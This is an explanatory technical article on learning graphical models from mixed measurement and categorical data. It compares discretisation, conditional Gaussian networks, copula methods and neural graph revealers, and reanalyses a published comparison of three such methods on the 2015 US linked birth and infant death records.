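Many real tables contain both measurements, such as weight, and categories, such as blood group. Most structure-learning methods accept only one kind, so the analyst has to convert the data first. The analyst might cut every measurement into bands for a Bayesian network search, build a matrix from several measures of association for a graphical lasso, or turn each category into a column of zeros and ones for a neural network. The three methods then start from different inputs, and each conversion can add some edges to the graph and remove others.

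### Cutting measurements into categories

Discretisation replaces a continuous variable with a few categories, such as age bands. Every column is then categorical, so the usual scores and tests for categorical data apply. A table of counts can also represent a dependence of any shape, including a U-shaped one that a correlation would miss. But discretisation can create false edges and hide real ones.

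Reducing a measurement to two categories can create a false edge. Let X, Y and Z be Gaussian variables with variance 1 that form a chain, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours. X and Z correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but they are independent given Y. Now suppose the table records only whether Y is above or below its median. Within each half, Y still varies, with a variance of 1 − 2/π = 0.363, and still affects both X and Z. Their covariance within each half is 0.64 × 0.363 = 0.233, and each has a variance of 0.233 + 0.36 = 0.593, so they correlate at about 0.39. A correlation of that size reaches the 5% significance threshold at about 26 rows.

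*A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proves that if three Gaussian variables all depend on one another, and two of them are independent given the third, then replacing the third with any finite number of categories leaves the other two dependent given the category.

Also splitting X and Z at their medians weakens the false dependence but leaves a correlation of 0.14 between them within each half of Y. With 1,000 rows, an arrow between X and Z raises the log-likelihood by about 9.5 on average, more than the 6.9 that BIC subtracts for the two extra parameters, so a score-based search will usually add the arrow. Although the arrow is false for the original measurements, it correctly describes the binned table, because X helps to predict Z when only the half of Y is known.

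Discretisation hides real edges because edges between categorical variables need many parameters. If two Gaussian variables are each cut into ten equal-sized groups, joining them in a Bayesian network takes 81 extra parameters, because the child needs nine probabilities for each of the parent's ten values instead of nine in total. A linear Gaussian edge takes one parameter. The count for discrete variables is the same in undirected models, where *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models* (Loh and Wainwright, 2012) gives (m − 1)² parameters for an edge between two variables with m levels each.

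With 1,000 rows, BIC's penalty is therefore 3.5 for the original pair and 280 for the binned pair. The original pair gets an edge once its correlation reaches 0.083, but the binned pair needs an underlying correlation between 0.6 and 0.65. BIC would miss even a correlation of 0.5 in the binned pair until the table had about 2,000 rows.

The number of categories determines which error is more likely. The middle column below gives the false correlation between X and Z in the chain when only Y is binned. The last column gives the underlying correlation, for a separate pair of variables that are both binned, at which the average gain in fit equals BIC's penalty with 1,000 rows.

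| Equal-sized categories | False correlation of X and Z given Y | Real correlation BIC needs |
|---|---|---|
| None (original values) | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.6 to 0.65 |

With few categories, a structure-learning method easily picks up the false edge, and with many categories it misses real ones. More rows help it recover the missing edges but also make it more likely to report the false edge.

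### Conditional Gaussian networks

A conditional Gaussian network keeps the measurements continuous. Each categorical variable has a table of probabilities given its categorical parents. Each continuous variable has a linear regression on its continuous parents, with a separate regression for every combination of its categorical parents' values. A category can therefore change a measurement's average, its spread, or the slope of its regression on another measurement.

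These networks do not allow an arrow from a continuous variable to a categorical one. The model's formulas require the measurements to be Gaussian within each combination of categories, and such an arrow would generally violate that requirement.

bnlearn, a standard R package for learning Bayesian networks, supports this kind of mixed network. Scutari (2026), in *Bayesian Network Structure Learning, Parameter Learning and Inference*, the manual for version 5.2.1, lists discrete, Gaussian, conditional Gaussian and zero-inflated networks, the last being for counts with many zeros. The manual for the older version 4.9.1, on RDocumentation, also includes conditional Gaussian networks, so both versions can learn from mixed data. By default, bnlearn returns an error if a user tries to set an arrow from a continuous to a discrete variable in a conditional Gaussian network. Tetrad, another program,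 offers the *Conditional Gaussian BIC Score*, which combines the fit of a conditional Gaussian model with a penalty on its parameters.

The ban on arrows from measurements to categories can add false edges to a graph as well as change the direction of arrows. Suppose a treatment lowers blood pressure, which reduces the risk of a stroke, and there is no other link between treatment and stroke. The true graph is treatment → blood pressure → stroke. Treatment and stroke are categorical, so the program can only connect them to blood pressure with arrows pointing into blood pressure. That makes blood pressure a collider, which implies that treatment and stroke are unrelated when blood pressure is unknown. But they are related, so with enough data the program adds an edge between them. The analyst may then wrongly conclude that the treatment affects strokes by some route other than blood pressure.

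The opposite arrangement also produces an extra edge. Suppose age and income are independent, and both affect whether someone owns a home. The only arrows allowed are from home ownership to age and to income, which would make age and income independent among owners. But a young owner is likely to have a high income, so the program adds an edge between age and income. That edge belongs in the CI graph but not in the true Bayesian network. In this kind of network, an arrow between a category and a measurement always points to the measurement, whatever the data contain, so its direction is not evidence about causes.

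Some types of edge also need stronger evidence than others. A categorical parent with ten levels adds 18 parameters to a continuous variable with no other parents if each level has its own mean and variance. With 1,000 rows, adding this parent improves the BIC score only if it explains about a tenth of the variable's variance, whereas a continuous parent needs to explain only 0.7%.

### One regression type per variable

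Undirected models avoid the problem of illegal arrows. *High-Dimensional Mixed Graphical Models* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2016) starts from the full undirected conditional Gaussian model, in which each combination of categories has its own mean and precision matrix for the measurements. With 20 yes-or-no variables, the model needs 1,048,576 precision matrices. The paper's simplified version lets the precision matrix change by a fixed amount for each yes-or-no variable and leaves out interactions among three or more such variables.

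Cheng and colleagues fit the model with one regression per variable, as in neighbourhood selection. Yes-or-no variables get a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a "yes", and measurements get a linear one. The regressions include products of variables, so the model can represent a correlation that differs between groups. For example, if two measurements correlate at 0.5 among men and −0.5 among women, and the two groups have the same size and averages, the overall correlation is zero. A graphical lasso given only the two measurements would miss this edge, but their model can find it.

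The number of parameters that must be zero for an edge to be absent depends on the types of the two variables. In a table with 20 yes-or-no variables and 10 measurements, the numbers are:

| Pair | Parameters that must all be zero |
|---|---|
| Two yes-or-no variables | 1 |
| A yes-or-no variable and a measurement | 10 |
| Two measurements | 21 |

The groups of parameters for different pairs of variables overlap. A parameter that lets a yes-or-no variable change the relationship between two measurements belongs to all three pairs of these variables, so wrongly estimating it as non-zero can add three edges at once. Cheng and colleagues penalise these shared parameters twice as heavily as the others. They also use a separate penalty for pairs of yes-or-no variables, set to a tenth of the main penalty in their simulations. These weights affect which types of variable appear most connected.

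*Selection and Estimation for Mixed Graphical Models* (Chen, Witten and Shojaie, 2014) extends the idea to more types of variable. It uses a regression suited to each variable's type: linear for Gaussian variables, logistic for yes-or-no variables, Poisson for counts, and exponential for positive quantities such as waiting times. An edge joins two variables if the coefficient between them is not zero.

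Regressions chosen one at a time may not fit together into a single joint distribution. Suppose a Gaussian variable x and a count y have an edge with coefficient θ. The joint formula then contains exp(−x²/2 + θxy)/y!, and integrating over x leaves a term proportional to exp(θ²y²/2)/y!. Unless θ is zero, the numerator eventually grows faster than the factorial, so the sum over y is infinite and the formula cannot define a probability distribution. Chen and colleagues list the restrictions for Gaussian, count, exponential and yes-or-no variables. Gaussian variables cannot have edges to counts or exponential variables, and two counts can only have a negative dependence. Yes-or-no variables can have an edge to any type.

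These restrictions would rule out ordinary findings, such as a positive link between how many cigarettes someone smokes and how many times they visit a doctor. Chen and colleagues show that the regressions can still recover the right neighbours when no joint distribution exists. But an edge then describes the regressions and no longer has its usual meaning of conditional dependence within a joint distribution.

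This model gives each edge a single coefficient, so it can miss dependences that are not monotone. If an illness is common among both underweight and overweight people but rare in between, a logistic regression on weight may give a coefficient of zero. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, can find this pattern, but Chen and colleagues note that such flexible methods often need more data when the type of each variable is known.

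### Latent Gaussian copulas

A third approach, described in *High Dimensional Semiparametric Latent Graphical Model for Mixed Data* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2014), assumes that each yes-or-no variable records whether a hidden continuous variable is above some cut-off. Under its copula model, each continuous variable, hidden or observed, is an increasing function of an underlying Gaussian variable. The method estimates the correlations between these Gaussian variables and passes them to the graphical lasso or a similar program.

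If both cut-offs are at the median, the formula is simple. With s as the share of rows in which both variables are above their medians, the underlying correlation is:

ρ = sin(2π(s − ¼))

This removes the false edge between X and Z in the chain X, Y, Z when all three variables are split at their medians. Two neighbours in the chain are both above their medians in 39.8% of rows, and X and Z are both above theirs in 36.1%. The formula turns these shares back into correlations of 0.8 and 0.64, and the partial correlation of X and Z given Y is again zero. The ordinary correlations of the yes-or-no columns are 0.59 and 0.44, which give X and Z a partial correlation of 0.14.

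Fan and colleagues state that their graph describes the hidden variables, not the observed ones. A copula method and a method for categorical data can therefore both be right when they disagree about the edge between X and Z. The observed X and Z are dependent given the observed Y, even though the hidden measurements behind them are independent given the hidden Y.

Fan and colleagues' method handles yes-or-no and continuous variables. Extending it to variables with more levels meant deriving a new formula for every combination of level counts. *High-Dimensional Undirected Graphical Models for Arbitrary Mixed Data* (Göbler, Miloschewski and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by using two older measures, polychoric and polyserial correlations. These estimate the correlation between two hidden variables, or between a hidden variable and an observed one, for any number of ordered levels. In the paper's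 simulations, the results were often close to those of a method given the hidden values.

The model has one number per pair of variables, so it cannot represent a U-shaped dependence or a correlation that differs between groups. It also requires ordered categories, such as income bands. Göbler and colleagues say that unordered categories, such as blood groups, have to be converted into a set of yes-or-no columns (dummy variables).

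Dummy variables fit the model badly. Nobody has two blood groups, so two dummies for blood group are never both "yes". Two hidden Gaussian variables with any correlation above −1 would sometimes both exceed their cut-offs, so the estimated correlation must be −1. Three variables cannot all have correlations of −1 with one another, because if two of them are exact opposites of the third, they are identical and their correlation is +1. The program must therefore adjust the correlation matrix before using it, which can affect other edges.

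### Independence tests for discretised data

Sun and colleagues use the same assumption in a test of conditional independence, which they call DCT. It works in three steps:

1. Split each discretised column in two at its mean. For each pair of columns, count the rows in which both are above the mean.
2. Find the correlation between the underlying Gaussian variables that would produce that share of rows.
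3. Use these correlations to estimate the coefficient between the two tested variables in a regression on all the others, and check whether it differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

In simulated data with 100 to 2,000 rows and 2 to 12 levels per variable, DCT rejected independence in about 5% of cases when the underlying variables were conditionally independent, as intended. The usual partial correlation test and the chi-square test rejected it much more often, and their error rates rose with the number of rows and conditioning variables.

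However, DCT misses more real dependences in small tables. It needed about 1,000 rows for satisfactory power, especially when one or both of the tested variables were continuous. Sun and colleagues suggest that splitting every column in two discards too much information.

DCT-GMM, the test for banded data mentioned earlier, is a newer version of DCT that keeps all the levels. Two columns with three levels each form a table with nine cells, and each cell gives an equation for the same underlying correlation. DCT uses one equation per pair of columns, while DCT-GMM finds the correlation that best fits all nine. According to *A Sample Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, this makes the estimated correlation less variable and the test more powerful, especially in small samples. The paper also mentions a 2025 permutation test by Dong and colleagues for zero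 partial correlation in discretised data.

Both studies also ran the PC algorithm with these tests on simulated graphs. With the partial correlation or chi-square test, the algorithm kept many false edges, and in the DCT-GMM study its results worsened with more rows. With DCT or DCT-GMM, it found fewer of the true edges but made fewer errors overall. Finding a high share of the true edges means little here, because a graph that joins every pair of variables contains all of them.

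The tests suit columns that record a quantity coarsely, such as income bands or a scale from mild to severe anxiety. Blood group and country of birth have no underlying Gaussian variable, and a test that corrects as if they did could remove a real edge.

### A covariance matrix built from several measures

Programs such as the graphical lasso and uGLAD need only a covariance matrix, so another approach is to fill in that matrix with whatever measure suits each pair. Shrivastava and Chajewska suggest this in their survey of methods for CI graphs:

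- For two measurements, they suggest the ordinary correlation or a rank correlation.
- For two categorical variables, they suggest Cramér's V, a rescaled chi-square statistic that runs from 0 for no association to 1 for full association.
- For a category and a measurement, the options include the correlation ratio, which runs from 0 to 1, and the point biserial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The analyst can also bin the measurement and use Cramér's V.

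Each entry is a reasonable summary of its own pair of variables, but the formula for a partial correlation combines several entries and assumes that all of them are ordinary correlations.

Cramér's V has no sign, which can hide an edge. Suppose A, B and C are yes-or-no variables, each with as many "yes" as "no" answers. A and B each correlate at 0.4 with C and at −0.16 with each other. Within either group of C, A and B are clearly dependent, with a correlation of −0.38. But Cramér's V for A and B is 0.16, exactly the product of the other two values, so the partial correlation computed from the V values is zero and the edge disappears.

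The matrix may also be impossible as a correlation matrix. Suppose one column records sex, another records whether someone smokes, and a third combines the two in four categories. If sex and smoking are independent, Cramér's V is 0 between them and 1 between the combined column and each of the others. In a correlation matrix, two variables that both correlate perfectly with a third must also correlate perfectly with each other. No set of Gaussian variables could therefore have this matrix, and its inverse does not contain meaningful partial correlations. Few analysts would include such a column on purpose, but overlapping codes for region, occupation or diagnosis can cause a milder form of this problem.

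The assembled matrix also does not correct for discretisation. When only Y in the chain is split at its median, its point biserial correlation with each neighbour is 0.64, the same as the correlation between X and Z. These three correlations give a partial correlation of 0.39 between X and Z given Y, so the false edge returns at full strength.

### When the inverse covariance matches the graph

Even if every entry in the matrix is an ordinary covariance, a zero in its inverse need not mean conditional independence when the variables are categorical. Loh and Wainwright worked out when it does. They replace each variable with m levels by m − 1 columns of zeros and ones, each marking one level, and take the covariance matrix of these columns. A yes-or-no variable needs only one column, but four blood groups need three and can't be coded as 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a single column.

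They proved that the inverse of this matrix matches the CI graph, apart from rare exact cancellations, if the graph is a tree (it has no loops) or is made of fully connected groups that meet at single variables. For these graphs, and under conditions similar to those for Gaussian data, the graphical lasso recovers the edges between yes-or-no variables even though its formula is based on a Gaussian distribution. For other graphs, Loh and Wainwright warn that the graphical lasso will generally be inconsistent, meaning that it may not recover the right graph even with unlimited data.

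The simplest failure occurs with four yes-or-no variables connected in a loop, 1–2–3–4–1, with no edges across the middle. In Loh and Wainwright's example, every entry of the inverse covariance matrix is nonzero, including the entry for variables 2 and 4, which should be zero because the two are independent given 1 and 3.

An inverse covariance matrix can account only for straight-line relationships. If a single yes-or-no variable separates two others, a straight line is enough, because the separating variable has only two values and a line can pass through any two points. In the loop, variables 1 and 3 together separate 2 from 4, and the probability that variable 2 is a "yes" depends on the four combinations of 1 and 3. A sum of two separate effects generally cannot match four probabilities. The same is true for variable 4, so the parts of 2 and 4 that the sums leave unexplained are correlated.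 Adding the product of variables 1 and 3 as an extra column makes the matrix entry for 2 and 4 zero, but choosing the right product requires knowing the graph.

The error can be very small. In Loh and Wainwright's example, each variable has a parameter of 0.1 and each edge a parameter of 2. Calculating the probabilities of all 16 combinations gives a partial correlation of about 0.003 for the pairs without an edge. A test at the 5% level would need about 370,000 rows to detect it.

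*Structure Estimation for Mixed Graphical Models in High-Dimensional Data* (Haslbeck and Waldorp, 2015) extends the result to mixed data. In its example, the same loop has binary variables at 1 and 3 and Gaussian variables at 2 and 4. The entry for the two Gaussian variables is correctly zero, because their means depend linearly on the binary variables. But the binary variables' probabilities depend nonlinearly on the Gaussian variables, so the entry for the two binary variables is not zero.

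This error is also small when the variables are weakly connected. The partial correlation of the two yes-or-no variables is about 0.004 with Haslbeck and Waldorp's edge parameters of 0.5, but about 0.09 with edge parameters of 1. In a table of 1,000 rows, the larger value is enough to add an edge under BIC. False edges are therefore most likely among strongly connected variables, where an analyst is most inclined to believe them.

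### One column per category in a neural network

According to Shrivastava and Chajewska, neural graphical models and neural graph revealers can handle any type of input. Neural networks usually take categorical variables in one-hot coding, which uses a separate column of zeros and ones for each category. For example, four blood groups become four columns, and each row has a 1 in exactly one of them.

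Training on squared error finds a dependence only if it changes an average, and one-hot coding partly removes this limit. The average of a one-hot column is the probability of that category, so training can detect any dependence that changes this probability. Suppose a measurement has the same average in two groups but varies more in one of them. Knowing the group does not help predict the measurement, but knowing the measurement helps predict the group, because extreme values are more common in the more variable group. A neural graph revealer counts paths in either direction, so it can find the edge between them.

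The columns for one variable also predict one another perfectly. If three of the four blood group columns are 0, the fourth must be 1. With one-hot coding, a neural graph revealer's penalty on self-prediction must also cover paths between columns of the same variable. Otherwise the network can predict blood group from the other blood group columns, and the graph can lose real edges.

The program must then combine many path scores into one edge. Two variables with ten levels each have 100 path scores in each direction, while two measurements have one. Adding up the scores favours variables with many levels, because small errors accumulate. Taking the largest score also favours them, because one of many scores is more likely to be large by chance.

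Rare categories have the opposite problem. A category that applies to 1% of rows has a variance of about 0.01, compared with 1 for a standardised measurement. Predicting the category perfectly lowers the average squared error by only about 0.01, which may be less than the penalty on the path needed for that prediction. A rare diagnosis can therefore end up with no edges, even if another column predicts it perfectly.

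## What did three methods find in the same birth records?

Shrivastava and Chajewska compared the graphs that a Bayesian network search, uGLAD and an NGR returned for the same table, which covered all 3,988,733 live births in the US in 2015. The records came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which links the birth certificate of each infant who died before its first birthday to the death certificate. According to CDC's *Public Use Data File Documentation 2015 Cohort Linked Birth/Infant Death Data Set*, the file contains 23,357 linked deaths, about one for every 171 births.

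With so many rows, chance has little effect on correlations between common variables. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.0005. So if two methods disagree about an edge between mother's age and type of insurance, for example, the cause is almost certainly the methods or how the data were prepared.

The three methods decided on edges as follows:

| | Bayesian network | uGLAD | NGR |
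|---|---|---|---|
| Data | All variables converted to categories | Original mixed data | Original mixed data, with one-hot columns for categories |
| Rule for an edge | Tabu search with AIC | Thresholds set by a small neural network | Path scores above a cut-off |
| Result | Directed graph, moralised for comparison | Undirected graph with signs | Undirected graph |

Shrivastava and Chajewska converted the data for the Bayesian network because they believed bnlearn could not mix continuous and discrete variables, although its manuals list a network type that does. For the NGR, they chose a cut-off that kept only the strongest edges, so the number of edges in that graph depended partly on their choice.

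### Shared clusters and disputed edges

The Bayesian network and the uGLAD graph had similar clusters of closely connected variables. One contained the parents' race and ethnicity, and another the mother's height, weight and body mass index (BMI). Others covered complications of pregnancy, complications of delivery, harm to the mother, treatment of the newborn, congenital anomalies, and the circumstances of an infant's death. Gestational age, delivery route, insurance, the parents' ages and a few other variables had many edges in both graphs. The NGR graph shared some of the clusters, but the connections between clusters differed among the three graphs.

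The shared clusters are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because the way CDC builds the file guarantees some of them. The columns for age at death, manner of death and autopsy apply only to infants who died, so any one of them shows whether the infant died, and almost any method will connect them. The codes for delivery route distinguish a first caesarean from a repeat one, so they partly duplicate the column for previous caesareans. The file also has two measures of gestational age.

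The individual edges matched much less well. Shrivastava and Chajewska report that, even after moralisation, the Bayesian network and the uGLAD graph each had more unique edges than edges shared with the other. Taken literally, this means that more than half the edges in each graph were missing from the other, and fewer than a third of all the edges appeared in both. The two graphs also differed greatly in their total number of edges. Neither paper gives a similar count for the NGR graph.

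Most of the negative correlations that uGLAD found had no matching edge in the Bayesian network. Negative partial correlations between parents of a common child are unlikely to be the main reason, because moralisation joins the parents whenever the search finds both arrows into the child.

Shrivastava and Chajewska suggest two other reasons, the conversion to categories and, more importantly in their view, the two methods' very different algorithms and objectives. Their NGR paper adds differences in assumed distributions and in training. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test any of them separately.

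### How little evidence AIC needs with four million rows

A search using AIC adds an edge if it raises the log-likelihood by more than one unit per extra parameter. For two Gaussian variables, an edge adds one parameter and raises the log-likelihood by about Nr²/2, where N is the number of rows and r the correlation. With 3,988,733 rows, the edge is added once r reaches about 0.0007, which explains 0.00005% of the variance. Under BIC the threshold would be about 0.002, which is also far too small to matter for most purposes.

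An edge between two yes-or-no columns also needs one parameter, so the same threshold of 0.0007 applies. An edge between columns with more levels needs stronger evidence. If two Gaussian variables are each cut into ten equal-sized groups, an edge between them needs 81 parameters, and AIC accepts it once the underlying correlation reaches about 0.007.

The AIC penalty rises steeply as a variable gains parents, because each new parent multiplies the number of parameters. A ten-level variable with five ten-level parents needs 900,000 parameters. AIC therefore allows many weak edges among yes-or-no variables, such as the checkboxes for complications, but limits how many measurements with many levels can be parents of the same variable.

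uGLAD works differently. Because its only input is a covariance matrix, extra rows make no difference unless they change the covariances. Nor does its threshold for an edge depend on how many levels a variable has, except through the numbers in that matrix. The two methods would probably have disagreed about many weak edges even if they had started from identical columns.

### What each graph contributed to prediction

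Shrivastava and Chajewska also tested how well an NGM predicted when given each graph. They trained one NGM on the moralised Bayesian network, one on the uGLAD graph, and one on a full graph, which connects every pair of variables. They compared these with logistic regression, the Bayesian network's own predictions, and an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate curve for each input. The NGR learned its own graph.

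The table gives the mean absolute error for gestational age and birthweight. For survival, AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to an infant who died than to one who survived. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing would score about 0.005 because deaths are rare.

| Model | Gestational age (weeks) | Birthweight (grams) | Survival, AUC | Survival, precision-recall |
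|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.512 ± 0.005 | – | 0.633 ± 0.004 | 0.182 ± 0.008 |
| Bayesian network | 1.040 ± 0.003 | – | 0.655 ± 0.004 | 0.252 ± 0.007 |
| EBM | 1.313 ± 0.002 | 345.2 ± 1.5 | 0.680 ± 0.003 | 0.299 ± 0.007 |
| NGM, full graph | 1.560 ± 0.067 | 394.9 ± 11.3 | 0.721 ± 0.024 | 0.197 ± 0.014 |
| NGM, Bayesian network graph | 1.364 ± 0.025 | 370.2 ± 1.4 | 0.752 ± 0.012 | 0.295 ± 0.010 |
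| NGM, uGLAD graph | 1.295 ± 0.010 | 371.3 ± 1.8 | 0.726 ± 0.020 | 0.269 ± 0.018 |
| NGR | 1.448 ± 0.133 | 369.7 ± 1.1 | 0.770 ± 0.009 | 0.269 ± 0.030 |

Neither supplied graph was better overall. The error for gestational age was 0.069 weeks, or about half a day, lower with the uGLAD graph, while the Bayesian network graph did better on survival. The birthweight errors differed by about one gram, less than the spread of either result. Shrivastava and Chajewska call it interesting that the two NGMs were similarly accurate despite their different graphs.

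The choice of model mattered more than the choice of graph. With the Bayesian network's graph, the AUC for survival was 0.655 for the Bayesian network and 0.752 for an NGM. That difference is nearly four times the one between NGMs with different graphs, though some of it may be because the Bayesian network also used the converted data. For gestational age, which model did better depends on the error measure. The Bayesian network had the lowest mean absolute error of all, but its root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, was 2.656 weeks, against 2.452 for the NGM with the same graph.

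Both learned graphs gave better results than the full graph on every measure in the table, although the gain in AUC from the uGLAD graph was tiny. A full graph allows every dependence that a sparser one does, so its poorer results must come from the training or from the way the model makes predictions. Restricting the network may therefore help whichever edges remain, so the better results don't show that the learned edges were good ones. A random graph with the same number of edges would have tested this, but the researchers did not include one.

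The spreads also show that the neural models were unstable. Shrivastava and Chajewska split the data at random 20 times, each time training on 80% of the rows and testing on the rest. With about 800,000 test rows, chance differences between test sets should change the average gestational age error by only 0.002 to 0.003 weeks. The EBM and the Bayesian network varied by about that much. The NGMs with learned graphs varied by 0.010 and 0.025 weeks, and the NGR by 0.133. Most of the variation in these neural models probably arose because training ended with different weights on different runs.

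The NGR results may also come from a different test. Shrivastava and Chajewska say they come from five-fold cross-validation, but the other rows in the table are identical to those in the NGM paper, which describes the 20 random splits.

### Why the cause-of-death scores cannot rank the graphs

The fourth prediction task was the cause of death, with 12 categories: alive, the ten most common causes, and all other causes. Shrivastava and Chajewska write that NGMs "particularly shine" at predicting the rare categories. Their evidence is the macro-averaged precision and recall, which give each category equal weight. Recall is the share of a category's cases that the model finds. Every NGM and the NGR had a macro-averaged precision of 0.497 and a recall of 0.500. The EBM, the best of the other models, had 0.228 and 0.166.

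A model that always predicts "alive" would produce these figures, if the average covers only two categories. In the data, 99.48% of infants were alive, so the model would have a precision of 0.9948 and a recall of 1 for that category, and zero for both in the other. Precision then averages 0.9948/2 = 0.497, and recall averages 1/2 = 0.500.

The papers do not report this behavior. It is an inference from the arithmetic, but the spreads support it. If the second category always contributes zero, the macro-averaged precision is half the overall precision, and its spread is also half as large. For the NGM with the Bayesian network graph, the spread is 0.00002208 for macro-averaged precision and 0.00004416 for overall precision. The other NGMs and the NGR show the same ratio. Three very different graphs also gave the same recall, with almost no variation between runs.

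If this inference is right, the cause-of-death scores cannot show which graph is better, and they undermine the claim about rare causes. A model that always predicts "alive" would have an average recall of 0.083 across all 12 categories. Logistic regression, the Bayesian network and the EBM scored between 0.130 and 0.166. If their averages cover all 12 categories, these three models identified some of the rare causes, while the NGMs identified none.

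### When both graphs have the edge but the trends are opposite

Similar accuracy did not mean that the two NGMs described the same relationships. Shrivastava and Chajewska plotted how each model's prediction for one variable changed as they varied another. They show six pairs:

| Pair | Edge appears in | Trends in the two NGMs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before pregnancy and at delivery | Both graphs | Agree: they rise together |
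| Marital status and weight gain | uGLAD only | Agree: married women gain more |
| BMI and weight gain | uGLAD only | Agree: women with high BMI gain less |
| Height and BMI | Both graphs | Opposite |
| Height and weight gain | Both graphs | Opposite |
| Insurance and start of prenatal care | Both graphs | Agree only for the main types of insurance |

In the NGM with the Bayesian network graph, taller women tend to have a higher BMI and gain more weight during pregnancy, but in the NGM with the uGLAD graph, they tend to have a lower BMI and gain less. Both models predict early prenatal care for women with Medicaid or private insurance and later care for women who pay for themselves or use the Indian Health Service. They disagree to some extent about less common types of insurance, such as military insurance.

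All the disagreements concern edges that both graphs contain, while two of the three agreements concern edges that only uGLAD found. The researchers chose these six pairs as illustrations and say the models generally agree more than the graphs suggest. Still, counting shared edges would not have revealed the opposite trends.

The plots are meant to show the prediction when only the second variable is known. For height and BMI, that prediction is the average BMI of women of each height, which anyone can calculate from the table without a graph. At most one of the two opposite trends can be right, but the papers do not report these averages.

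### Variables tied together by arithmetic

The height trends are especially fragile because the variables involved are not separate measurements. Branum, Kirmeyer and Gregory (2016), in *Prepregnancy Body Mass Index by Maternal Characteristics and State*, a report on the previous year's birth certificates, explain that BMI comes from the mother's reported height and weight before pregnancy. With weight in pounds and height in inches, the standard formula is:

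BMI = 703 × weight / height²

Weight gain is probably weight at delivery minus weight before pregnancy. This is an inference from the column names, since the guide to the linked file lists all three without giving a formula. CDC's *The Public Use Natality File*, a guide to the 2015 birth records, lists a separate reporting flag for weight gain and a shared one for BMI and height. The weight gain column has no negative values, so the subtraction cannot hold for women who lost weight.

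An exact formula relating variables violates faithfulness because it creates independences that the graph does not imply. Suppose the risk of diabetes in pregnancy depends only on weight. The true graph has an arrow from weight to diabetes, and arrows from weight and height to BMI. A woman's height and BMI determine her weight, so her weight adds nothing to a prediction of diabetes that already uses both. Weight and diabetes are therefore independent given height and BMI, and a method that relies on faithfulness may delete the arrow between them.

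The CI graph does even worse because it holds all the other variables fixed. Any two of weight, height and BMI determine the third, so diabetes has no edge to any of them, even though diabetes risk depends entirely on weight.

The effect is weaker in real data because CDC records height in whole inches and BMI to one decimal place, so the formula holds only approximately. The formula is also nonlinear, which matters for a method that uses covariances. Dividing the variables into categories weakens the link further, because a weight band and a height band do not determine a BMI band. Converting the data to categories for bnlearn may therefore have changed which of these edges the search could find. uGLAD has a different problem, because the inverse of a covariance matrix becomes very sensitive to small changes when one column nearly duplicates a combination of others.

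These formulas can also reverse the sign of a relationship, depending on what is held fixed. A woman who is 64 inches tall and weighs 150 pounds has a BMI of 25.7, while a 68-inch woman of the same weight has a BMI of 22.8. With weight held fixed, taller women always have a lower BMI. If weight can vary, the sign depends on how much weight increases with height. The 68-inch woman has the higher BMI only if she weighs more than about 169 pounds.

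Weight gain behaves similarly. In an invented example, each extra inch of height goes with 4 pounds more weight before pregnancy and 0.2 pounds more weight gain. After accounting for height, weight before pregnancy and weight gain vary independently, with standard deviations of 40 and 15 pounds.

| What is held fixed | Change in weight gain per extra inch of height |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.2 pounds |
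| Weight at delivery | −0.3 pounds |
| Weight before pregnancy and at delivery | 0 |

The second result is negative because a taller woman probably weighed more before pregnancy, so if she weighs the same at delivery as a shorter woman, she probably gained less. The third result is zero because the weights before pregnancy and at delivery already determine the gain.

An NGM predicts each variable from its neighbours, so the supplied graph determines which variables the model holds fixed. Both graphs joined height to weight gain, but only the uGLAD graph joined BMI to weight gain, so the two NGMs predicted weight gain from different sets of variables. Each could have learned a correct relationship for its own set, in which case a perfect prediction method would average over the unknown neighbours and give the same trend in both models. The NGM paper's method instead starts the unknown values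 at their averages and adjusts them step by step, which may leave some influence of the original neighbours in the plot. This likely explains the opposite trends, but the papers do not test this explanation.

Errors in the records add to the problem. Branum and colleagues note that people often overstate their height and understate their weight. A woman of 64 inches who reports 65 lowers her recorded BMI by about 3%, so errors in height create a negative association between recorded height and BMI. Missing values would create a strong positive correlation if an analyst left their codes in as numbers, because CDC codes an unknown height as 99 and an unknown BMI as 99.9, both far above most real values. Neither paper describes how the researchers handled these codes.

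### Rare outcomes

Shrivastava and Chajewska report that the graphs they recovered were sensitive to class imbalance, where some categories are far more common than others. They give no measurements of this effect, but the arithmetic shows how imbalance can lead the methods to different graphs.

Suppose a congenital anomaly affects one birth in 10,000, or about 400 in this table, and half of those infants die. The anomaly raises the risk of death almost a hundredfold, but because it is so rare, its correlation with death is only about 0.07. The three methods would treat it very differently:

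- For the Bayesian network, adding an arrow from the anomaly to death raises the log-likelihood by more than 770 units. AIC asks for one.
- uGLAD receives an association of 0.07, if the covariance matrix uses the ordinary correlation, and its learned thresholds may set such a small entry to zero.
- For the NGR, knowing about the anomaly reduces the average squared error for an unscaled death column by about 0.00002, so even a light penalty would remove the path.

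A strong medical relationship can therefore be an obvious edge for one method and negligible for another. Adding rows does not shrink this particular difference, because the correlation and the average squared error stay the same.

Shrivastava and Chajewska suggest adding artificial cases of the rare categories or giving them more weight in training. Both can help a model learn about rare deaths, but reweighting can change the graph. Suppose two independent conditions each increase the risk of death. If an analyst gives extra weight to the infants who died, the two conditions generally become dependent in the reweighted data, and a Bayesian network search may add a false arrow between them. In principle, the CI graph does not change, because weights that depend only on survival do not affect whether two other variables are independent given survival and everything else. Rebalancing could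 therefore create a new disagreement between the methods.

### What the comparison cannot separate

The Bayesian network and uGLAD differed in the form of the data, the assumed distribution, the rule for including an edge and the search method. They also differed in what an edge meant, and moralisation only partly removed this difference because it links parents with weak edges that uGLAD may leave out.

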